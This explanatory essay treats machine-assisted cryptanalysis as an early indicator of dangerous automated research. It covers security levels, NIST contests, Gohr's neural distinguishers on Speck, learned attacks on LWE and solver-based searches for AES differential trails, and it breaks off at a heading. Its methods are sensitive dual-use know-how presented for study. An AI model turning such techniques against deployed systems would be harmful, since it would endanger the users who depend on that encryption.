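# Machine-assisted cryptanalysis as an early indicator of dangerous automated research

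## What does it mean to break a cipher, and how is progress measured?

Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat ciphers, digital signatures and the other mathematical schemes that keep data private and show who sent it. Cryptographers have used computers for this work for decades. In 2026, large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, began to find new attacks largely on their own. That December, Anthropic (2026) and its rival OpenAI jointly announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Some people said that AI had "cracked" encryption, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought that was the wrong word for what the companies had found. Such confusion is common because cryptographers use "attack" for anything from a program that recovers a key overnight on a laptop to a calculation that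 no machine will ever finish.

### What the schemes rest on

A symmetric cipher uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the sender and receiver must both have the key. The most widely used is AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES scrambles 16 bytes at a time by repeating a short sequence of substitutions and mixings, known as a round. It uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 12 or 14 with longer keys. A single round is easy to undo, and the cipher's strength comes from repeating it. Hash functions such as SHA-256 also scramble data in rounds, but without a secret key. They reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint, and an attacker usually tries to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Cryptographers call ciphers, hash functions and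 other basic building blocks primitives.

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a key for a symmetric cipher. The receiver publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt, and keeps a second, private key for decrypting. In principle anyone could compute the private key from the public one, so the scheme depends on that computation taking too long. In RSA, which dates from 1977, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt. A large quantum computer could find them quickly, so NIST has standardised post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such machines. Its main encryption standard, ML-KEM, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot appears to be very hard. ML-KEM's lattices are structured, meaning they have extra algebraic symmetry,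 which keeps keys small but might also help an attacker. Unstructured lattices lack this symmetry, so they need larger keys.

A digital signature reverses this arrangement. The holder of the private key computes a short string from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the string matches the message. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that web browsing needs both signatures and ciphers, because the browser checks a signature to make sure it has reached the authentic site and then encrypts the traffic with a symmetric cipher. An attacker who can forge signatures can therefore impersonate a bank without decrypting anything. ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, also uses structured lattices.

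Nobody has proved that any of these schemes is secure. Public-key schemes rest on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that certain mathematical problems, such as factoring, have no feasible solution. *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* (benwr, 2026) points out that somebody could in principle find a fast algorithm tomorrow. Proving that no such algorithm exists would be a major achievement, since it would also settle the famous open question of whether P equals NP. Security proofs in cryptography are conditional, because they show only that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve the underlying problem. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, the rules for its post-quantum contest, made such proofs optional and noted that they generally depend on unproven assumptions, though they can rule out common kinds of attack.

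Symmetric ciphers usually lack even a conditional proof of this kind, because their designers do not base them on a single hard problem. *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard* attributes the consensus that AES is secure to decades of cryptanalysis. The paper's own proofs are narrower. One covers a technique that eliminates wrong keys by looking for differences between messages that could never occur under the right key. It shows that a common form of this technique needs at least 2^66 messages chosen by the attacker, but the bound does not apply to techniques not yet invented.

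Confidence in a cipher rests on a record of failed attacks rather than on proof. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that confidence must come from a system's ability to withstand rigorous scrutiny, and that an absence of attacks is no substitute. (Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products.) The strength of such a record depends on who attempted the attacks. Twenty-five years of failure by human specialists is strong evidence about what human specialists can find but weaker evidence about what a new kind of searcher can find, so better machines can lower confidence in an old assumption before they have broken anything.

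### Mathematics, software and devices

News reports use "break" for at least three different events. The most serious is the discovery of a shortcut in the algorithm itself, which weakens every correct implementation and can be remedied only with a larger key or a different algorithm. More often, a programmer has made a mistake in implementing a sound algorithm, and a patch fixes it. The third is a side channel, where the algorithm and the code are both correct but the device leaks information through the time it takes or the power it draws. An attacker must be able to measure the leak, and engineers can respond with shielding or with code whose running time does not depend on the key.

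Entries in NIST's first post-quantum contest, which opened to public attack in 2017, show how a cipher can be attacked through its mathematics, its software or its timing. Two researchers recovered the secret of one entry, Edon-K, in less than a minute from its mathematics alone. The sample code for LOTUS did not provide the protection its design promised, though the design itself was not broken. Critics of LAC reported a timing attack. Of these three, Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counts only Edon-K as broken, because the tally covers written specifications and excludes software errors, timing and deliberately induced faults.

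In practice, a cipher's mathematics is rarely the weakest part of a system's security. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2019) puts the chance that a reader's computer has a remotely exploitable flaw close to one, and an intruder who exploits it can copy the keys, whatever their length. Flaws in the mathematics are rarer but have wider effects. Patching one program does not fix them, and they also expose old traffic that somebody recorded.

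### Counting the work

A claim to have broken an algorithm means little unless it specifies what the attacker gains and needs. The worst outcome is key recovery, which yields the secret key or something that works equally well. A distinguisher, which tells a cipher's output from random data better than chance, achieves less. NIST's rules were strict enough for small gains to count. An encryption scheme had to hide everything about a message, even from an attacker who could obtain decryptions of up to 2^64 other ciphertexts. A signature scheme had to prevent the forgery of any message, even by someone holding signatures on 2^64 messages they chose. An entry called Giophantus failed the encryption requirement even though its key was not recovered, because attackers could tell encryptions of different messages apart far more often than by guessing.

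An attacker mainly needs computation. The security level of a scheme is the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations in the best known attack, so 128 bits of security means about 2^128 operations, and each further bit doubles the work. A very large data centre with a million processor cores, each performing a billion operations a second, would take about 10^16 years to perform 2^128 operations.

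| Operations | One core | A million cores |
|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | under 5 minutes | under a millisecond |
| 2^64 | about 585 years | about 5 hours |
| 2^128 | about 10^22 years | about 10^16 years |

The last figure is several hundred thousand times the age of the universe. In July 2026, Anthropic published a shortcut that its model had found for attacking HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The shortcut moved the smallest version of HAWK from the middle row to the top row.

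However, an "operation" has no fixed size, so security levels are less exact than they look. NIST estimates that breaking AES-128 takes 2^143 logic gates, well above 2^128, because testing a single key takes tens of thousands of elementary steps. Bernstein found that two NIST documents from 2016 rated the same task, finding a collision in a 256-bit hash function, at 80, 128 or 146 bits depending on the kind of machine and the unit. Counting only steps also leaves out memory. Aumasson considers an attack on a 128-bit key that takes 2^100 steps, compared with 2^128 for trying every key, but needs 2^99 units of memory. Anyone able to build that much memory could build processors instead, and about 270 million of them, each trying its share of the keys, would also finish in 2^100 steps.

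Aumasson proposes plainer labels for this reason. A primitive is "broken" if an attack takes around 2^80 operations, which someone could carry out now or soon, and "wounded" if it takes around 2^100, where further improvement might make the attack practical. If an attack on a 256-bit cipher takes 2^220 operations, the cipher is only "attacked", because the attack is faster than exhaustive search but users don't need to do anything about it.

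### Rounds, margins and growing keys

Cryptanalysts seldom get results against full ciphers, so they work on weakened versions. A reduced-round attack breaks a version of a cipher with some of its repeated rounds removed. The gap between the attack and the full cipher is the security margin, which can be measured in rounds or bits. The AES attack that Anthropic published in July 2026 covers seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, leaving a margin of three rounds.

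The attack also assumes chosen plaintexts, meaning that the attacker picks messages, has the victim encrypt them under the unknown key, and studies the results. This assumption is standard but generous to the attacker. The attack needs about 2^105 chosen plaintext blocks. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) calculates that just transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years.

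Reduced-round results accumulate slowly, and they include two kinds of progress that are easy to confuse: much faster attacks on rounds already broken, and attacks that reach more rounds. The best attack on six rounds of AES went from 2^72 operations in 1998 to 2^44 in 2000, and the best on five rounds went from 2^21.5 in 2018 to 2^16.5 a year later. Reaching another round is much harder. Researchers had reached seven rounds, for the longer keys, by 2000. Aumasson concludes from this history that designers have been too cautious, and in early 2020 proposed nine rounds for AES-128 and eight instead of 20 for the cipher ChaCha. In a July 2026 revision of the paper, three weeks before Anthropic's announcement, Aumasson still called the margins overly generous. The case for keeping them is that they protect against methods nobody has thought of, and twenty years of slow human progress is weak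 evidence about those.

For public-key schemes, the security margin is measured in bits and can be small. The designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, estimated that an attack on its smallest version would take 2^151 gates, eight bits above the 2^143 that NIST required. They said this estimate could be off by 16 bits in either direction. Bernstein, who draws attention to these figures, worked on competing designs and is a persistent critic of NIST, but the figures come from Kyber's own team.

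Public-key schemes also come in many key sizes, so it matters how an attack's work grows with key length. Asymptotic complexity describes this growth as keys become very large. If a fixed number of extra key bits always multiplies the work by the same factor, the attack takes exponential time, and designers can make it impractical with somewhat longer keys. If doubling the key length only multiplies the work by a constant, the attack takes polynomial time, and longer keys give little protection. Concrete complexity is the work required at the key sizes people actually use. An attack can look strong on one measure and weak on the other. Goldwasser says that a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices, which Anthropic published in November 2026, would need resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems, however much it interests theorists.

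Quantum search shows how far the two measures can diverge. Grover's algorithm needs only about the square root of the usual number of trials, which seems to cut an attack on AES-128 from 2^128 trials to 2^64. But the steps must run one after another, and splitting the job among many machines loses most of the gain. NIST estimates the number of quantum gates needed by dividing 2^170 by the number of steps a machine can run in sequence. With 2^64 steps, roughly what an ordinary computer can run in sequence in a decade, the attack takes 2^106 gates.

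Factoring records measure progress more directly. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu published a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number and the largest in its series that anyone has factored. A member of the team that factored the 250-digit number in 2020 said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that the ten extra digits should roughly triple the computation required. RSA keys in use have more than 600 digits.

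### Why candidates fall

NIST chose AES through an open contest and has since used the same method for hash functions and post-quantum schemes. Designers submit complete specifications, NIST publishes them, and anyone may attack them. For the post-quantum contest, NIST defined five categories of security strength in advance. In the lowest category, any attack must require at least as much computation as searching for an AES-128 key. After each round, NIST drops some entries and lets the designers of the rest make repairs, which it calls tweaks.

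NIST has been running a contest for additional signature schemes since 2022. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, it advanced nine candidates to the third round and allowed about two years for that phase (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). It dropped five others, for performance or security reasons according to Quantum Computing Report's *NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Digital Signature Candidates to Third Evaluation Round*. HAWK was among the nine, but its designers have since withdrawn it, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*.

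The procedure is meant to produce losses of this sort, and they are frequent. By Bernstein's count, researchers had shown by November 2023 that 33 of the 69 entries in the 2017 contest were easier to break than AES-128, at least in their smallest version. They showed this for 21 entries during the first round. NIST picked 28 of the original entries for the second round, and ten of those failed later, including SIKE, which lasted until 2022, when an attack broke it in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The count doesn't distinguish near misses from collapses. EMBLEM, for example, missed the target by an estimated seven bits. The failures were not independent either, since four of the ten shared a mathematical basis and one line of attack broke all four.

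A machine breaking a candidate is unremarkable in itself, because people were breaking candidates at a high rate before language models could help. Better measures of progress are how long specialists had tried and failed to break it, how many bits of security the attack removed, and how much humans helped.

### Dangerous automated research

Dangerous automated research is research that machines mostly carry out and whose results could cause wide harm before defenders can respond. The difficulty of a discovery does not determine whether it meets this definition. A shortcut for breaking a cryptographic scheme could do great damage if every browser used the scheme and replacing it took years, but it would harm no one if the scheme had never been deployed. Engineers call the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly cryptographic agility, and a system with this ability can survive discoveries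 that would otherwise ruin it.

Cryptanalysis might give early warning of dangerous automated research. The work needs no laboratory or human subjects, so little besides computing power holds a capable machine back. Researchers measure progress in bits and rounds, and can compare it with decades of published results. Many results are quick to check. Anyone can confirm Lu's factor, for example, by dividing by it. Benwr thinks cryptography is the most immediate real-world use of mathematics. If so, a jump in machines' mathematical ability should have practical consequences there early. The strains of automation may also show early, since Anthropic expects researchers to fall behind in checking what models find, as software maintainers already have with bug reports. Finding a weakness early also gives defenders time, a benefit that Anthropic and OpenAI cite for testing their models in this field.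 But cryptanalysis would give useful lead time, the interval between a warning sign and the harm, only if machines become good at it before they become good at research in fields where the harm would be worse.

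## What have neural networks learned to detect in cipher output?

A neural network is a program that adjusts many internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples, so it can learn only if the examples contain a pattern. Aron Gohr, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained one on a small cipher with most of its rounds removed, and it outperformed a strong conventional test. Cryptographers had long doubted that a network would find anything in cipher output, because a well-designed cipher's output looks random. Gohr's experiments contradicted Bruce Schneier's statement in the textbook *Applied Cryptography* that neural networks did not suit "the high-entropy, seemingly random world of cryptography", which Gohr (2019) quoted in a talk about the work, *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*.

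The cipher was Speck32/64, which the US National Security Agency published in 2013 for small devices. It encrypts 32 bits at a time with a 64-bit key, in 22 rounds.

### From pairs of messages to a key

Gohr built on differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts two messages that differ in chosen bits and studies how the difference spreads. An ideal cipher would make every output difference about equally likely. After a few rounds of a real cipher, some differences are much more common than others, and cryptanalysts list the probabilities in a difference table. In Speck, the spread is irregular because each round adds numbers, and a carry may or may not run into the neighbouring bits.

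The two messages in each of Gohr's pairs differed in a single bit. Of the ten million training examples, half were encryptions of such pairs under random keys, with the cipher cut to between five and eight rounds, and half were random. The network, of a kind cryptographers call a neural distinguisher, took both ciphertexts as a 64-bit input and returned a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 or more classified the pair as real. The network had only about 100,000 adjustable parameters, and for five to seven rounds it beat the difference table after a few minutes of training on one graphics card.

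| Rounds of Speck32/64 | Accuracy of difference table | Accuracy of network | Pairs the network needs to rule out chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | about 12 |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | about 27 |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | about 170 |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% | about 11,500 |

The last column gives the number of pairs needed to distinguish each method from random guessing. Someone who guesses at random on *n* pairs gets half of them right on average, and the standard deviation of that share is 0.5/√*n*. At seven rounds the network is right 11.6 percentage points more often than a guesser. That lead equals three standard deviations when *n* is (3 × 0.5/0.116)², or about 170, and a guesser would do that well only about once in 700 attempts. The difference table needs about 270 pairs to reach the same threshold. An attacker who can request thousands of encryptions can therefore use a test that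 is wrong nearly 40% of the time. At eight rounds ordinary training failed, and the network learned only after Gohr first trained it on an easier version of the task.

To recover a key, the attacker collects ciphertexts encrypted with one more round than the network can handle. Each round of Speck32/64 uses its own 16-bit subkey, derived from the main key, so the last round has 65,536 possible subkeys. For each guess, the attacker undoes the last round and gives the results to the network. A correct guess produces output of the shorter cipher, which scores higher on average than the results of a wrong guess. Choosing the inputs carefully lets the attacker add further rounds at the start. In 1,000 trials on nine rounds, each with 64 chosen pairs, the right subkey ranked first in 35.8% of trials with the network's scores and 13% with the difference table. Its mean rank was 52 with the network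 and 264 with the table.

When an attacker undoes just one round with a key guess that has only a few wrong bits, the result is still partly recognisable. Wrong guesses can therefore reveal something about the right key, although cryptographers often assume they don't. Gohr used the scores of wrong guesses to decide which subkeys to try next, so the attack tested very few of them. It broke 11 of the 22 rounds in an average of 15 minutes on one thread of a desktop processor, equivalent to about 2^38 encryptions. The best earlier attack, which Itai Dinur published in 2014, needed about 2^46.

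The network reduced the computation the attack needed but did not extend it to more rounds. Dinur had already put the time complexity of attacking 12, 13 and 14 rounds at 2^51, 2^57 and 2^63, the last barely faster than trying every key. *SoK*, a review of the field up to May 2024 by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, reports that later teams used networks to make a 13-round attack practical and to recover keys at 14 rounds. The 14-round attack assumes that the attacker also holds encryptions under other keys with a known relation to the target key, and it still leaves eight rounds of Speck32/64 unbroken.

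### What the network had found

Gohr's network outperformed the difference table, even though the table already contained the probability of every output difference. To find out why, Gohr combined both ciphertexts of a pair with the same random mask, which changes their values but preserves the difference between them. At five rounds the network could still distinguish masked pairs from unmasked ones with 70.7% accuracy, so it was evidently using something besides the difference.

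In *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (2021), Benamira, Gerault and colleagues explained most of the gain. They partly decrypted the pairs that the five-round network scored highest and found a pattern two rounds before the output, where certain bits nearly always differed and others nearly always agreed. About 88% of real pairs show this pattern, and the network accepted more than 99% of those. The network received only the final ciphertexts, but it had learned to detect traces of an earlier stage at which the difference was still easy to predict.

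This also explained why Gohr's starting difference works better than the one a cryptanalyst would normally pick, which is the one most likely to produce a particular result after five rounds. Another difference does so with a probability of 2^-9, against 2^-13 for Gohr's, but a network trained on it reached only 75.9% accuracy. Gohr's single-bit difference gives the most predictable result after three or four rounds, where the useful traces lie.

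Benamira and colleagues then built a distinguisher without a neural network. For each ciphertext pair, it tries the 4,096 possible values of the relevant part of the last subkey, undoes one round with each, looks up the resulting differences in a table and averages the probabilities. Its accuracy was 93.0% at five rounds, 78.8% at six and 60.3% at seven, with the same amount of training data as the network and, by the team's estimate, slightly less computation. At five rounds it agreed with the network on 97.6% of pairs. The original comparison had also been uneven, because the table used only the difference between two ciphertexts while the network used the ciphertexts themselves. When the team retrained the network on differences alone, its accuracy fell slightly below the table's.

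The gain therefore came mostly from better use of statistics that cryptanalysts already knew how to exploit. Benamira and colleagues suspect that the network learned something like differential-linear cryptanalysis, an established combination of two classical techniques. This does not account for a small lead at seven rounds. Later work that Gerault and colleagues review traced further information to how particular bit values affect carries, and turned it into explicit rules that improve ordinary difference tables.

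The network learned from raw examples to detect a signal that specialists had not used in six years of studying Speck, and researchers took two more years to explain it. But Gohr chose the difference, framed the learning task and designed the attack around the network's scores, and he says that manual cryptanalysis was crucial to all of this. As a sign of automated research, the experiment shows a machine doing one step of an expert's work unusually well.

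### Where the signal runs out

Gohr's paper started a small field. The 2025 edition of *Survey*, the review by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, counts 238 works that cite Gohr's paper, 71 of them on neural distinguishers. Yet the best accuracy in the 2024 edition for eight rounds of Speck32/64 is still 51.4% when the network gets one pair at a time under Gohr's conditions. Researchers have automated the training and tried many newer network designs without improving on that figure.

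Networks score much higher when each example contains more ciphertexts. One team reported 93.9% at eight rounds with 64 ciphertexts (32 pairs) per example, and another reported 65.0% with 128. These scores are hard to compare with Gohr's, because anyone who collects 32 pairs can also add up 32 single-pair scores. Gerault and colleagues find no demonstration that networks learn anything extra from processing the pairs together. Gholizadeh Shahrbejari and Ebrahimi Atani (2026), in *Rich Input Representations in Neural Differential Cryptanalysis*, argue that a fair comparison must count the ciphertexts each method uses, and that fixing the number of examples instead can change which method performs better.

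The recent gains in rounds are on other small ciphers. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) reports distinguishers for 14 rounds of Simon32/64, three more than earlier networks of the same type, and 17 rounds of Simeck32/64, two more. Both ciphers have 32 rounds. The pairs differ by a rotation of their bits as well as by a fixed difference, and the key-recovery attack, on 17 rounds of Simeck, assumes related keys. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) describes a version of Gohr's network that needs less computation.

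On larger ciphers the networks also stop well short of the full design. These are among the best single-pair results in the 2024 review:

| Cipher | Block size in bits | Full rounds | Rounds reached | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | 32 | 22 | 8 | 51.4% |
| Speck128/256 | 128 | 34 | 10 | 59.3% |
| Simon128/256 | 128 | 72 | 20 | 50.7% |
| GIFT-128 | 128 | 40 | 7 | 55.4% |
| Ascon permutation | 320 | 12 | 4 | 50.7% |

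A distinguisher for a large cipher is harder to turn into an attack. Speck128/256 uses 64-bit subkeys, so scoring every guess for the last round would take 2^64 trials, compared with 2^16 for Speck32/64. The cipher's design also matters. Benamira and colleagues tried a toy version of AES with 16-bit blocks. At three rounds, the network scored 61.0%, slightly below the 62.3% scored by a difference table. On a toy AES with 32-bit blocks, the same size as Speck32/64, the network learned nothing significant.

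Some published claims go much further. One team reported a network that recognised the output of the full 28-round GIFT-64 with 96% accuracy, and of the full cipher PRIDE with 100%. Gerault and colleagues reject both claims because the paper's evidence falls far short of what a break of a reputable full cipher would require. Another claim, covering seven rounds, rested on 64.9% accuracy on the training data, but the network had memorised its examples and its accuracy on fresh data was 50.0%.

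### Networks trained on lattice problems

Researchers at Meta and several universities have tried a different approach on public-key cryptography, targeting the Learning with Errors (LWE) problem. A structured version of LWE underlies ML-KEM. The secret is a list of *n* whole numbers, where *n* is the dimension. Each public sample consists of a random list of the same length and a single number *b*. To compute *b*, a program multiplies the secret and the random list entry by entry, adds up the products, adds a small random error and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number *q*, the modulus. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret from about *n* samples, but with them nobody knows an efficient method for well-chosen sizes, on ordinary or quantum computers.

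*SALSA* (Wenger, 2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict *b* from the random list. *TAPAS* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2025) explains that a network that predicts better than chance must have learned something about the secret, which an attacker can extract with well-chosen queries. For instance, changing one entry of the input shifts the true answer by a known amount if the matching secret entry is 1 and has no effect if it is 0, so the attacker compares the network's predictions before and after the change.

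The original SALSA worked up to dimension 128 on secrets with three ones and the rest zeros. Only about 340,000 such secrets exist, so a program could have tried them all. SALSA also needed millions of samples under one secret, far more than an eavesdropper could expect to collect. Versions published in 2023 and later needed only 4*n* samples for dimension *n*, which they recombined and processed with lattice reduction, a classical technique that finds combinations with smaller numbers. One of these, *SALSA VERDE* (2023), reached dimension 512 and also handled secrets containing -1, and its successor reached dimension 1,024. All versions depend on the secret being sparse, meaning that most of its entries are zero.

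Sparse secrets help because networks are bad at arithmetic that wraps around. Gohr gives the simple example that standard machine learning struggles to determine whether a 64-bit number contains an odd or even number of ones. In LWE, the running total wraps each time it passes *q*, which happens more often when the secret has more non-zero entries. Lattice reduction shrinks most of the columns of numbers, but some stay at full size, and researchers call these the "cruel" region. Until 2026, the learned attacks failed if more than three of the secret's non-zero entries were in that region.

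Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, raised that limit to eight. They trained the network on up to 400 million examples and repeated them many times, which worked better than using each one once. They also replaced the final statistical step, which fills in the easy part of the secret, with a procedure that eliminates zeros one at a time. The table gives the largest number of non-zero entries that each method has recovered in secrets made of zeros and ones. Cool & Cruel is a rival attack that uses the same lattice reduction but guesses the hard entries by brute force.

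| Dimension | Size of modulus | 2026 attack | Earlier SALSA versions | Cool & Cruel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 70 | 33 | – |
| 512 | 28 bits | 12 | – | 12 |
| 512 | 41 bits | 75 | 63 | 60 |

The team points out that such records can mislead, since a secret with many non-zero entries may happen to have few in the cruel region. Success rates are better evidence, and they also improved. At dimension 512 with the 41-bit modulus, the new attack is expected to recover 91% of secrets with 63 non-zero entries, compared with 15% for SALSA VERDE. The preparation took about 42 million processor-hours, nearly all of it for one data set at dimension 256. In that setting, the attack still recovered a secret with 65 non-zero entries when it used a hundredth of the data, repeated 50 times. Larger networks did not improve the results.

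ML-KEM is far from these settings. Its smallest version has dimension 512 and a 12-bit modulus, and its secret entries range from -3 to 3, with an average of about 350 of the 512 being nonzero. The small modulus is itself an obstacle. In the data that Saxena and colleagues published, lattice reduction at dimension 512 cut the spread of the numbers to about 40% of the original with a 41-bit modulus, but only to 90% with a 12-bit one. With the 12-bit modulus, the network therefore has to learn from samples almost as hard as the originals. Alfarano and colleagues make no claim about schemes beyond basic LWE, though they expect others could adapt the method to structured variants.

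The nearer concern is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. It is slow, so some designers use sparse secrets to speed it up.

### Are the learned attacks better than classical ones?

*Benchmarking Attacks on Learning with Errors* (Wenger, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) compared the two approaches using ML-KEM's sizes but artificially sparse secrets. SALSA and Cool & Cruel recovered secrets with 9 to 11 non-zero entries in 28 to 36 hours. The primal attack, the standard classical method, recovered none in more than 1,100 hours. Meta's researchers have since cited the benchmark as evidence that AI attacks match or beat classical ones on weakened problems. They count Cool & Cruel, which did better than SALSA, as an AI attack because it finishes with linear regression, although it contains no neural network.

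Specialists in lattices disputed the comparison. *Cool + Cruel = Dual, and New Benchmarks for Sparse LWE* (Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues, 2025; accepted at Eurocrypt 2026) shows that Cool & Cruel is a case of a dual attack that Martin Albrecht published in 2017. A dual attack uses short vectors from a companion lattice to test whether a guess about the secret is right. SALSA trains its network on the same reduced data, and Karenin and colleagues think the network implicitly carries out a test of this kind. Benamira and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Speck, but the evidence for SALSA is weaker because nobody has analysed a SALSA network and reproduced its behaviour without machine learning.

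Karenin and colleagues also tested primal attacks tuned for sparse secrets. On a smaller problem, of dimension 128, one such attack succeeded in all ten attempts and Cool & Cruel in eight, in comparable time on the same machine. On the first of the ML-KEM-sized problems, the team ran only its own attack, which succeeded in five of six attempts, within six hours, on one server with a 96-core processor and a single modern graphics card. Cool & Cruel had reportedly succeeded in two of ten attempts, taking at least 28 hours on a cluster with 256 older cards. The tuned attack also recovered a secret with 12 non-zero entries, one more than the benchmark's best result, in about 36 hours. The 2024 result had compared the learned attacks with a badly configured alternative.

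Alfarano and colleagues nevertheless wrote in April 2026 that their attack outperforms methods without machine learning at comparable budgets. Their tables compare it with Cool & Cruel and earlier versions of SALSA, but not with the tuned primal attack. The two teams worked on different problems, so no published test shows which attack works better on secrets with 70 or more non-zero entries.

It is not yet known whether learned attacks could go further. Saxena and colleagues cite *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* (Shafran, Malach and colleagues, 2024) for the argument that machine learning faces no built-in barrier here. Even if that is right, we can infer little from it about the resources an attack would need, and the 2026 improvements came from more data and better statistics at a fixed network size. Designers of homomorphic encryption have reason to watch both kinds of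 attack, since some have proposed secrets with only 22 or 24 non-zero entries, in much larger dimensions, for systems meant to offer 128 bits of security.

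## How do search programs find attacks within a known class?

Some search programs work from a cipher's specification, rather than learning from samples of its output as the newer neural distinguishers do. The cryptanalyst picks a class of attacks, writes down the rules that every attack in the class must obey, and passes them to a solver, a general-purpose program of the kind that businesses use for planning. If the solver finishes, it either returns the best attack in the class or proves that none beats a certain bound. Attackers use these tools to look for a good attack, and cipher designers use them to look for a reassuring bound.

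### Writing a cipher as inequalities

Mouha, Wang and colleagues showed how to do this with very little code in *Differential and Linear Cryptanalysis using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2011). Integer programming minimises or maximises a sum whose variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities, where some or all of the variables must be whole numbers. The standard example is AES, seen from the defender's side. In a differential attack, like Gohr's on Speck, the attacker wants a likely differential trail, which is the sequence of differences between the two messages from round to round.

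AES arranges its 16 bytes in a four-by-four square. Each round replaces every byte using a fixed table called a substitution box, or S-box, then shifts the rows sideways, mixes the four bytes of each column and adds part of the key. The model ignores the values of the bytes. It has one variable per byte, which is 1 if the two messages differ there and 0 if they agree. Most steps then need no inequality: the S-box always gives different outputs for different inputs, shifting the rows only moves the variables around, and adding the same key to both messages leaves their difference unchanged. The mixing step does need one. If any byte in a column differs, at least five of the eight bytes entering and leaving the step must differ. With a variable *M* that is 1 when the column contains a difference, the rule becomes

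5*M* ≤ (differing bytes in) + (differing bytes out) ≤ 8*M*.

The solver minimises the number of active S-boxes, meaning those whose inputs differ. A further inequality requires at least one difference at the start, since two identical messages would otherwise give a minimum of zero. *Automating the Search for Cryptanalytic Attacks* (Eichlseder, 2024) fits the whole program on one slide.

For four rounds the minimum is 25. One pattern that reaches it starts with a single differing byte, which the mixing step spreads to four. Shifting the rows moves those four into separate columns, so the next mixing step spreads them to all 16 bytes. Each column can then shrink back to one differing byte, which leaves four, and 1 + 4 + 16 + 4 = 25. The designers of AES had already proved this minimum by hand. The solver confirmed it in under 0.4 seconds on one processor core, although 64 variables allow 2^64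 patterns. It was this fast because it can rule out many patterns at once. For each group of patterns, it first lets the variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve. If no solution, fractional or whole, has fewer differing bytes than the best known pattern, the solver discards the whole group.

Every active S-box makes a trail less likely. The university course text *AES Security and the Wide Trail Strategy* explains that the most common output difference for any input difference occurs for at most 4 of the 256 possible inputs, a probability of 2^-6. With at least 25 active S-boxes, a four-round trail therefore has a probability of at most (2^-6)^25 = 2^-150. The table applies the same calculation to other minimums that Mouha and colleagues computed.

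| Rounds of AES | Fewest active S-boxes | Upper limit on the probability of one trail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2^-6 |
| 2 | 5 | 2^-30 |
| 3 | 9 | 2^-54 |
| 4 | 25 | 2^-150 |
| 7 | 34 | 2^-204 |
| 10 | 55 | 2^-330 |

### What the bound leaves open

Only 2^127 pairs of 128-bit blocks have a given difference. If a trail has a probability of 2^-150, the expected number of pairs that follow it is 2^-23, or about one pair for every eight million keys. Even an attacker who encrypts every possible block will almost certainly find no pair that follows a particular four-round trail, and AES has at least ten rounds.

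But an attacker only needs a starting difference that often leads to the same final difference, and pairs of messages can get from one to the other along many trails. Daemen and Rijmen (2001), who designed AES, accept in *The Wide Trail Design Strategy* that many unlikely trails could add up to a likely result. They argue that nobody could predict where this happens, because it depends on the key. They say that limiting single trails is sound but "doesn't result in a proof of security".

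The bound also assumes that both messages use the same key. If the keys may differ, the model needs variables for the key, and the search becomes much larger. David Gerault, Marine Minier and Christine Solnon modelled that problem with constraint programming, which allows more kinds of rules than linear inequalities. The problem is still used to test new solvers, according to the *Proceedings of the 2025 XCSP3 Competition* (2025).

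Other attacks do not need a likely trail. *Mixture Differential Cryptanalysis* describes a test for five-round AES. The attacker encrypts a chosen set of messages and counts the pairs whose output difference falls in a particular set. For AES the count is always a multiple of 8, and for a random scrambling it usually isn't. With 2^32 chosen messages the test succeeds more than 99% of the time, although no single trail through five rounds has a probability above 2^-156. Key-recovery attacks, including the one Anthropic published in July 2026, reach seven rounds. None of these results contradicts the bound, which covers only one kind of attack.

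### Better attacks and better ciphers

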